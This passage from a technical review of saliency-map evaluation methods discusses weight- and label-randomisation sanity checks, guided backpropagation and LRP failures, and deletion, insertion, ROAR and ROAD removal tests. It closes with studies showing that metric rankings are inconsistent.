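"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) runs the weight test by computing a map for an image, randomising some of the network's weights and computing the map again. It randomises the weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts with the layer nearest the output and works down to the input, with a new map at each step. Independent randomisation changes one layer and leaves the rest trained.

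The label test used a second network, trained on the same images with shuffled labels. Such a network can fit its training data only by memorising it. This one matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the map could not have explained how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

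For photographs, they used Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection, and randomised it in 17 steps. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). They compared maps with four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation of the pixel scores, which compares only their order.
- The same correlation after taking absolute values, so that a score of −5 counts as 5.
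- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.
- The correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each map.

Unrelated random maps scored close to zero on all four.

### Which maps changed

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed in the weight test, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heatmap. For a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray, the guided backpropagation maps with trained and random weights were almost indistinguishable. Shuffling the labels visibly changed these maps, but most of the digit still got positive scores.

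Part of this result came from a bug in the original code, which kept the maps of both guided methods identical when the early layers changed. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed the bug, but also found that randomising the last layer still left the guided backpropagation map identical. The safer conclusion is that guided backpropagation ignores the late layers, which turn the network's features into a choice of class.

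Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. In maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several steps of randomisation, and the absolute values stayed highly correlated with those of the original map. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed, because randomisation had scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which against it. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map, from a network trained on shuffled labels, for a legitimate explanation.

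### Outlines that need no training

An edge detector is a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network and no training data, yet its output looks very similar to some saliency maps. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps also changed least when the trained weights were replaced by random ones. Edges often coincide with features that seem relevant, such as a beak, so viewers who expect the map to explain the prediction tend to see an explanation in it.

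Convolution alone can produce edges in a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform region, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at a border, so the border shows up in the map. This happens even with a random filter and the plain gradient, which passes both tests. Crisp edges are therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything, whichever method produced the map.

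Multiplying by the input brings the picture into the map more directly. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, where the ones belong to a pen stroke. Multiplying these by the random numbers 0.3, −1.2, 0.8, −0.5 and 2 gives 0, 0, 0.8, −0.5, 0. Other random numbers would change the stroke's values, but the black background pixels would stay at zero. If the software displays absolute values, every map shows the stroke. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied real inputs by random vectors and found that the structure of the input dominated the product, especially for sparse images such as digits.

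*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), claimed that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who helped develop Integrated Gradients, disputed what this means for their method. Their reply, titled *A Note about* followed by the workshop paper's title, blamed two choices in the analysis.

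Two choices in the comparison raised the correlation between the maps from trained and random weights. The first was taking absolute values. With the signs kept, the correlation on MNIST dropped to zero. The second was counting black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image and always score zero when the baseline is black. If two maps agree on those zeros, their rank correlation is about 0.98 even when all the other scores are unrelated. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the remaining pixels, still with absolute values, the correlation fell to about 0.4. It went no lower because both maps are multiplied by the same image. Two random vectors multiplied by the same digit image also correlate at 0.42.

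Sundararajan and Taly's numerical results agree with the later ones of Adebayo and colleagues. The two groups disagree about how much the map's appearance matters, and both are partly right. The scores of Integrated Gradients do depend on the weights, and Sundararajan and Taly saw their total shrink towards zero as they randomised the network. But software usually stretches each map to the full colour range, which hides the total, and often drops the signs as well. Sundararajan and Taly accept that careless displays lose this information and recommend showing positive and negative scores separately.

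### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, begin with a small random network. It has one layer of filters with ReLUs, followed by a weighted sum for each class. For one patch y of the image, the guided backpropagation map is proportional to

Σᵢ max(0, Vᵢ) · wᵢ · [wᵢ·y > 0],

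where wᵢ is filter i, Vᵢ is its weight in the class score, and the bracket is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 if it doesn't. The filters that respond all point, more or less, in the direction of the patch. Their sideways deviations are random and cancel when there are many of them, so the sum points in the direction of y. In other words, the map shows the patch itself. Putting all the patches together approximately restores the image.

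The plain gradient has Vᵢ where guided backpropagation has max(0, Vᵢ). About half of the Vᵢ are negative, so the contributions to the plain gradient cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation looks clean because it removes the negative signals. This also removes information about the class, because only the Vᵢ differ between classes, and with many filters the average of their positive parts is the same for every class.

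This works because convolutional filters are small. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 numbers, and Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 filters is enough to restore a patch with an error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, each unit has a weight for every pixel, so far more units are needed. With 4,096 hidden units, guided backpropagation returned noise. Even with 70,000 units and an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the picture was poorer than with 64 convolutional filters. The deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus also returned noise, but its maps became recognisable when Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest response in each small window.

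Training changes the map somewhat. Unlike random filters, trained filters don't point in all directions, so they fail to respond to some patches, such as those without edges, and these drop out of the map. In VGG-16, a widely used image network, guided backpropagation restored every detail of a photograph of a cat when the weights were random, but lost much of the background when they were trained. Whether the last, fully connected layers were trained or random made almost no difference. The map therefore mainly reflects which patterns the convolutional layers learned to let through, and hardly reflects how the network distinguishes between classes.

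Nie and colleagues confirmed this with an adversarial image, a photograph altered very slightly to mislead the network. VGG-16 classified the altered photograph of a panda as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed drastically, while the maps from guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network stayed almost the same.

### How other backward rules lose the last layers

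Sixt and colleagues found that the problem extends to most methods that modify the backward pass, though for a different reason. One common variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a table of non-negative shares. Suppose two units in each layer pass 60% of their relevance to one unit below and 40% to the other:

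- If all the relevance starts at the first unit, it becomes (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496).
- If it all starts at the second unit, it becomes (0.4, 0.6), then (0.48, 0.52), then (0.496, 0.504).

After three layers, the starting point of the relevance, which is where the class comes in, hardly affects the map. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices returns the same pattern whatever relevance it starts from. The later layers can change only the pattern's scale, which software removes when it displays the map.

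Negative shares can prevent this. If the shares are 1.2 and −0.2, relevance that starts at the first unit becomes (1.2, −0.2) and then (1.48, −0.48), so the results from the two starting points move further apart. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other in this way, and it was the only modified method to pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed too. The basic LRP rule also still depended on the later layers, but on ReLU networks it amounts to gradient times input.

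They measured the effect on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and with ResNet-50, a deeper network. For methods with the problem, the map for the correct class and the map for a random class had an SSIM close to 1. For the others, it was between 0.4 and 0.8. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the positive-only LRP map for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the one for "King Charles spaniel". Some researchers use the basic rule for the last layers and a positive-weighted rule below them. On VGG-16, this made the maps respond to randomisation, but only whole regions brightened or dimmed, while the details inside each region stayed the same.

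Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the usual test images show a single object, so there is no dog in the picture for the cat's map to highlight by mistake. They also allow that some uses may not suffer much, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local details are predictive in themselves and the whole brain is affected. Later work has not removed the problem. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) still treats it as a central puzzle and argues that earlier theories explain individual behaviours without unifying them. Sarpong and Commey list failure on these tests as the typical fault of methods with modified backward rules.

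### Objections to the measurements

Methods score well on the original tests when their maps change a lot. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object that a map can change for bad reasons or stay similar for good ones. Several of them helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their arguments can be checked independently.

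Noise is a bad reason. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and so, nearly, is the whole factor. A method that returned random speckle would therefore get the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks behave partly like noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with explaining the network.

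Randomisation starts with the upper layers, so the maps before and after it can be similar for a good reason. Write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part, still trained, and g is the upper part, now random. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel, whatever g is, so a faithful map must give the pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and found that lake surfaces and grass remained irrelevant in the LRP maps, while faces and the outline of a fish still stood out.

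Strong responses in the lower part also tend to dominate the output of a random upper part. Suppose a unit receives equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, and the strong ones are at least ten times as large. If the weights are random and centred on zero, and the strong inputs' combined contribution is positive, the chance that the weak inputs' combined contribution exceeds it is at most about 3%.

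Some networks' outputs hardly change when one layer is randomised. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated. A saliency map that changed completely would have misrepresented how little the network had changed.

Binder and colleagues also compared methods by replacing the highlighted patches with blurred ones and recording the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the ranking by randomisation. They conclude that the weight test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass. This seems right, but the near-identical maps for cat and spaniel remain a problem, because they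 came from a single trained network with no randomisation.

### Objections to the tasks

A map can also stay the same because the images in the task contain only one object. In MNIST that object is a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both give maps of the digit, and both maps may be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks for which they knew where a correct map should differ from a random network's.

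In one experiment, researchers deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, the trained network's guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a network with random weights. In another experiment, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Each network's maps highlighted the object that determined its label.

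They also placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a fixed set of five classes, including espresso, and the other photograph was irrelevant. Maps from a random network covered both photographs. After training, the network labelled about 77% of new pairs correctly, and the maps they show covered only the espresso. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well in all these tests.

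Yona and Greenfeld infer that the original tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation. Their experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but they don't show that its maps depend on the class being explained. No label depended on the baboon, so the convolutional layers could learn to suppress it for every class, and the account by Nie and colleagues would then predict a map without the baboon. A harder test would train one network to recognise both objects and compare its maps for "espresso" and "baboon".

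Results from one setting may not carry over to another. Binder and colleagues cite *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) for the finding that the same method can perform very differently when the model and the task change. On images, maps from methods that leave the gradient unmodified changed when the weights were randomised, as did maps from DeepLIFT. For Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell close to zero when only the last layer was randomised, though the study notes that results can depend on how the random weights are drawn. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them.

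### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two replacements for the weight test. The "smooth" version deals with noise by adding random noise to the input 50 times and averaging the resulting maps before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. Gradient methods lost the most from this. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts for a small part of the differences.

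The "efficient" version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

score = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained).

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's pixel scores, which is low when most scores are alike and high when they spread evenly over many values. A positive result means that the map became more disordered, as expected if it had reflected something learned. The method needs only two maps per image, but it can't detect changes in where the scores are, because a histogram ignores position. If randomisation only rearranged the scores among the pixels, the map could look completely different and the result would still be zero.

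The ranking of methods depended heavily on the version of the test. Guided backpropagation, one of the two methods that failed the 2018 test, now ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. No method ranked first in all four combinations of network and dataset. Hedström and colleagues included random scores as a control, which ranked lower in the efficient version than in the original test, as they should. Even so, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one form of LRP ranked below the random scores in some settings.

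They also rated the tests by checking whether the results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. A perfect test would score 1. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69, depending on the setting, and the revised versions between 0.53 and 0.74. Each revision beat the original in 12 of 16 settings, often by less than the variation between runs. These modest improvements don't make the rankings dependable. Every method they tried responded to randomisation to some degree, so all of them passed when the test was treated as a yes-or-no question.

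### What a pass or a failure establishes

A method that fails this test is unsuitable for tasks that depend on what the network learned. If the map is the same whether or not the network learned anything, nobody can use it to debug the network or find out which cues it picked up. Similarly, a map that does not depend on the weights of the last layers cannot explain a choice that those layers make. Adebayo and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks that depend on what the network learned, since a map that stays the same after randomisation may still contain information about the network's architecture.

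Passing the weight test shows much less than failing it does. For the earlier model, 3·x₁ + 0.1·x₂, a faulty program might swap the coefficients, giving x₁ a score of 0.1 and x₂ a score of 3. It would pass because its scores change whenever the weights change, but both scores would be wrong.

Researchers still cite passing these randomisation tests as evidence of faithfulness. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) introduces the tests as a way to "assess the faithfulness of an explanation beyond visual evaluation". *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses cascading randomisation, compares the maps by absolute rank correlation, and takes their low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Low similarity shows that the highlighted regions depend on the weights, but maps of random speckle would also have low similarity.

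## Does removing what the map highlights change the prediction?

A faulty program that swaps the coefficients of 3·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ passes a randomisation test, but deleting the inputs can reveal the error. At the input (1, 1), the output is 3.1. Setting x₁ to zero lowers it to 0.1, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it only to 3. The first input therefore matters more here, and a map that ranks x₂ first is wrong. Removal tests on real networks work the same way, by deleting the features that a map ranks highest and recording the effect on the output.

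### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two scores that are now widely used. They wanted a test that needs no human annotation, because scoring a map against a box drawn around a car would penalize it for correctly showing that the network relies on the road.

The deletion score takes four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their score in the map.
2. Remove the highest-ranked pixels, run the network again and note the probability of the class.
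3. Repeat with the next pixels until none are left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction removed and measure the area under the curve.

A good map produces a steep drop and a small area. The insertion score starts with every pixel removed and restores them in the same order, so a good map produces a large area.

For example, suppose an image consists of four equal patches. The network gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.1 when all four are missing. Patch A adds 0.4, B adds 0.3, C adds 0.1 and D adds nothing.

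| Test and order | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A B C D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Deletion, D C B A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.675 |
| Insertion, A B C D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so its area is 0.25 times the average of its two end points. The first row's total area is therefore 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.325. Random orders would average 0.5. The 0.325 is hard to interpret without that comparison, because the area also depends on how confident the network was at the start.

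The last two rows have the same area because they use the same images in opposite order. Insertion is equivalent to deleting the least relevant pixels first, provided both use the same replacement for missing pixels. Many studies therefore report two deletion orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies continue until they have used all the pixels, but some stop at 50%, 30% or even 3.6%. Stopping after one patch in the example would test only whether a map ranks A first.

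### Removing words

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. They call such passages rationales, and use the same word for the passages that a model or an explanation method selects. Their first measure of faithfulness is

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ,

where m(x)ⱼ is the probability of the predicted class j for the text x, and x \ r is the text without the rationale r. A large drop suggests that the rationale influenced the prediction. The second measure, sufficiency, concerns whether the rationale alone contains enough signal for the prediction. One can measure it by the drop from m(x)ⱼ to m(r)ⱼ, in which case a small drop is good.

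Suppose a model gives a film review a probability of 0.95 of being negative, and the map highlights "a waste of time". Deleting that phrase lowers the probability to 0.60, so its comprehensiveness is 0.35. Keeping only that phrase gives a probability of 0.90, a loss of only 0.05, so the phrase is sufficient for the prediction. If the review also contained "I walked out", deleting "a waste of time" might lower the probability only to 0.93. Its comprehensiveness would then be 0.02, although it would still be sufficient.

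DeYoung and colleagues found a similar gap in people's own rationales. Annotators often marked enough text to justify a label but not all the evidence, so the researchers collected complete annotations for some of the datasets. They present their measures as a starting point and say that how to measure faithfulness is still an open question. One difficulty is that deleting words can leave broken sentences of a kind the model rarely saw in training. Removal tests for generated text have the same problem.

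### The replacement also affects the output

An ordinary image network needs a value for every pixel, so "removing" a patch means replacing it with something else. The choice of replacement can mislead the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues note that it may mistake an oval region restored to a plain canvas for a balloon. For insertion, they therefore start from a heavily blurred image, which avoids sharp edges and gives every method a higher score. For deletion, they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and they want it to fail as quickly as possible. However, a replacement that makes the classifier fail quickly may do so wherever it is placed.

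Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and the original network must have failed largely because the altered images were unlike its training images. The drop in an ordinary deletion curve combines this failure with the effect of losing evidence.

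*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion at least starts near the original image. It also finds that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. The paper uses this to explain why RISE excels at insertion while the paper's own method leads on deletion. The choice of test can therefore favour one style of map over another.

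### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR (remove and retrain). They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, up to a fixed share of the image, with the average colour, and train five new networks on the altered images. They repeat this for shares from 10% to 90%. If the missing pixels held information that the rest of the image lacks, the new networks should be less accurate. They compare each saliency method with a random ranking and with an edge detector.

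On three collections of photographs, Hooker and colleagues found that removing the pixels chosen by the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation did less damage than removing random pixels, at every share of pixels they tried. SmoothGrad did not beat the random ranking either, but two of its variants did far better. One squares the scores from the noisy copies before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. Both appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues leave the reason for the variants' success to future work.

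ROAR deals with the unfamiliar images, but it no longer tests the network that produced the maps, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as indicating the key features of a dataset more than those of a particular model. ROAR also requires a great deal of training. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets.

Hooker and colleagues use an artificial example to show how much retraining the model can matter. Their data have 16 features, which all share a source of noise, but only four carry a signal about the label. When they deleted the 12 features without signal first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy held up until they began deleting the other four. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score.

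The formula for the data suggests that a linear model fitted to all 16 features would use the 12 signal-free ones to subtract the disturbance, so its output would depend on them. A retrained model could instead cancel most of the disturbance by comparing the four signal features with one another. ROAR therefore correctly identifies where the data hold information about the label, but the quick fall in accuracy is still valid evidence of what the original model used.

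### Filling the gaps less visibly

Retraining also lets the network use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the test blanks it out. The retrained network can then read the answer from the position of the blank, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

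They express the problem in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the altered image x′, the class C and the mask M, which marks the removed pixels,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The first term on the right is the information that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information that the mask alone gives about the class. The third is the information that the mask would add once the altered image is known. If the blanked pixels are all one colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

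To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values, using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete pictures. A random mask has no such informative shape, which may partly explain why random rankings did so well in ROAR, though Hooker and colleagues used different images.

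Rong and colleagues' own method, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one). When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise. With this filling, retraining made little difference to how the methods ranked (the rank correlations between results with and without retraining were 0.84 and 0.94 for the two deletion orders), so ROAD omits it. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

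The new filling also made the rankings from the two deletion orders agree much better. When removed pixels were filled with a constant colour and the networks were retrained, the two rankings of eight methods had a correlation of −0.01. One method came last when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but top when the least relevant were. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61.

ROAD doesn't completely remove the information in highlighted pixels, because it fills in each removed pixel from its neighbours. A pixel removed from a blue sky is replaced with blue. Removing scattered pixels may therefore erase little of the information they held, while removing large connected regions erases more. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. Agreement between two deletion orders doesn't rule out this bias, since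 both may share it.

### Hiding patches from a transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each as a vector and mixes the vectors through attention. Researchers can therefore remove a patch without putting anything in its place. The software excludes the patch from the attention computation, so its weight is zero and the remaining weights again add up to 1. In the earlier example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, removing the first position changes the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. The method works only for networks built this way, and a network that was never trained with missing patches may change its prediction simply because patches are missing, whatever they showed.

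In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared this with more common replacements on breast MRI. Each of their 1,022 samples shows one breast and is labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They split the samples by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. They tested seven saliency methods: Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, two that use only attention weights and three that combine attention with gradients.

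They tried four replacement strategies: black patches, white patches, patches set to the scan's own minimum brightness, and attention masking. The black and white values lay outside the range of any test scan. This comparison covered the five methods that explain a particular class. The deletion scores of two of them, with lower values better, were:

| Replacement | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
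|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Scan's minimum brightness | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM was barely distinguishable from a random ranking, and the confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, Grad-CAM did much better than the random ranking. The gap widened mainly because the random ranking's score rose from 0.355 to 0.512, while Grad-CAM's stayed between 0.323 and 0.347. Masking random patches did much less harm than painting them black. A model that returned the same probabilities for every scan would average 0.33 across the three classes. The scores for black patches are close to that figure, as one would expect if the patches disabled the model wherever they were placed.

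Poolpol and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM led partly because its maps are specific to one class. When they averaged its maps over the three classes, its score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. The two methods that use only attention weights, which are the same for every class, scored 0.407 and 0.413. A deletion test for one class therefore puts maps of general importance at a disadvantage.

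The classifier was right on only 57% of the test samples. Poolpol and colleagues reply that a faithful map should describe whatever the model learned, however well the model performs. This is correct, but the methods may rank differently on a stronger model, as they accept. Their tables also give the GMAR method two different scores, 0.412 and 0.445, on what seems to be the same test. This discrepancy does not affect the main contrast between black patches and attention masking.

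### Adversarial replacement

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) looked for a way to replace removed features that would suit sound and brainwave recordings as well as images. Their method, AIM (adversarial information masking), first makes an adversarial copy of the whole input, altered slightly in ten steps to increase the network's error. It then replaces the features to be removed with their values from this copy. They make the alteration just strong enough that replacing every feature reduces accuracy to about the level of guessing.

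They check each replacement method with random rankings. If the ranking is random, deleting the most relevant features first should give the same curve as deleting the least relevant first, so the gap between the curves should be zero. On brainwave recordings divided into time windows, the average gap was 0.126 when they replaced features with zeros and 0.003 with AIM. On sound, represented as a picture of frequencies over time, the gap was 0.088 with ROAD-style interpolation and 0.001 with AIM. On images, replacement with zeros passed this check as well as AIM did.

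AIM gave the best agreement between the two deletion orders in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and type of feature. Most of those 30 involved sound or brainwave tasks. On ImageNet, interpolation did better for all three networks, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for AIM. Hsieh and colleagues didn't test transformers or language models.

AIM makes small changes to feature values, chosen to harm the prediction, instead of removing the features. For the model 3·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ at the input (1, 50), deletion ranks x₂ first because x₂ contributes 5 to the output and x₁ contributes 3. But if an adversary may change each input by at most 0.1, changing x₁ can lower the output by 0.3, while changing x₂ can lower it by only 0.01, so the adversarial test favours a map of sensitivities. Two removal tests can therefore disagree about a map even if neither contains an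 error.

### When the evidence appears twice

Suppose the earlier example, min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), has a third input that does not affect the output. A map that gives the first two inputs 0.5 each and the third 0 is reasonable. The output stays at 1 until both of the first two inputs are deleted, so the area under the deletion curve is 0.5. For the function 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, the same map gives an area of 0.33. The area is larger in the first case because either input alone keeps the output at 1, not because the map is worse. A test that stopped after one deletion would wrongly suggest that the top-ranked input did not matter.

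Photographs contain many redundant cues. Hooker and colleagues found that a model could reach 63.53% accuracy with a random tenth of the pixels. They recommend measuring accuracy at many levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop, which may show that the last of a set of redundant cues has been removed. This helps if the map ranks the whole set highly, but not if the set is larger than the share of pixels the test removes.

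Retraining makes redundancy harder to handle, because the new network can switch to cues the old one ignored. In the invented hospital example, the classifier used only the corner mark, so a correct map highlights only the mark. ROAR would erase it from every scan and train a new classifier, which might learn to detect the tumours instead. If the new classifier stayed accurate, ROAR would give the correct map a bad score. Deleting the mark without retraining would change the original classifier's output.

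### How consistent are the scores?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined the tests with statistics that psychologists use to check whether raters agree. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test images, using one convolutional network that was 86% accurate on CIFAR-10. They treated each image as a rater and ranked the methods by their removal scores on that image. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and about 0 if the rankings are random.

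The highest value for the consistency of rankings across images was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The value fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which tended to rank consistently, and to 0.22 with the edge detector included but pixels replaced with random colours instead of the average colour. A method with the best average score may therefore not provide the best map for the next image. Rong and colleagues' better way of filling in removed pixels does not settle this question, since their correlations compare rankings over a whole dataset.

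The ranking of methods also depended on the order of deletion. With the average colour as replacement, gradient times input ranked best when the most relevant pixels were deleted first and worst when the least relevant were deleted first. The edge detector was among the best methods when the least relevant pixels were deleted first, although it ignores the network. It gives low scores to large plain areas, and replacing these with the average colour removes little that helps to recognise an object. Signed maps had another disadvantage in this order, because pixels with the most negative scores were deleted before those with scores near zero.

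Tomsett and colleagues also tried a third score, the correlation between each pixel's relevance and the effect of changing that pixel alone. It correlated only weakly (0.00 to 0.34) with the score from deleting the most relevant pixels first, and slightly negatively with the score from deleting the least relevant first. They stress that results from one network show what can go wrong but not how often. Scores also disagree in other studies, for example the three removal scores in the brain-scan study by Akter and colleagues.

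In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) conclude from experiments across methods and metrics that existing evaluations rest on implicit assumptions and don't compare saliency maps fairly or meaningfully. The claim that the comparisons aren't meaningful seems too strong to hold in every case. The gap between 0.336 and 0.512 in the breast MRI study is large, and it has a clear meaning for that classifier and that way of hiding patches. Small differences between methods deserve much less trust, particularly if their sign changes depending on what replaces the hidden parts of the image.

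### What a good score supports

Researchers still use these tests to support broad claims. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, report that Grad-CAM, with deletion, insertion and weight-randomisation checks, "confirms that predictions follow the signing hand". Deletion can show that their network's confidence depends on the highlighted pixels, at least for the particular replacement used, but showing that those pixels belong to the hand requires comparing them with the hand's actual position. Deletion also can't rule out that the network uses the background, because a redundant background cue may have no visible effect until the hand is removed.

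The breast MRI result supports the claim that hiding Grad-CAM's highest-ranked patches from the attention layers lowers this classifier's confidence faster, on average, than hiding random patches. Applying the claim to another model, or to another way of removing patches, requires running the test again. The average is weak evidence about a single patient's scan, and the deletion curve for that scan would be more relevant.

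## Can identical predictions come with different maps, and different behaviour with the same map?

Removal tests compare a map with the behaviour of one network. Comparing two networks can expose other problems, often without any data. If two networks return the same probabilities for every input but get different maps, part of the map reflects something other than the predictions. Two networks can also get the same map for an input but behave differently near it, and then nobody can infer that behaviour from the map. Simple formulas are enough to construct both cases.

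### Adding one function to every logit

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose someone adds the same function g(x) to every logit. The probability of class c becomes

exp(S_c + g) / Σₖ exp(S_k + g) = exp(g)·exp(S_c) / (exp(g)·Σₖ exp(S_k)) = P(c).

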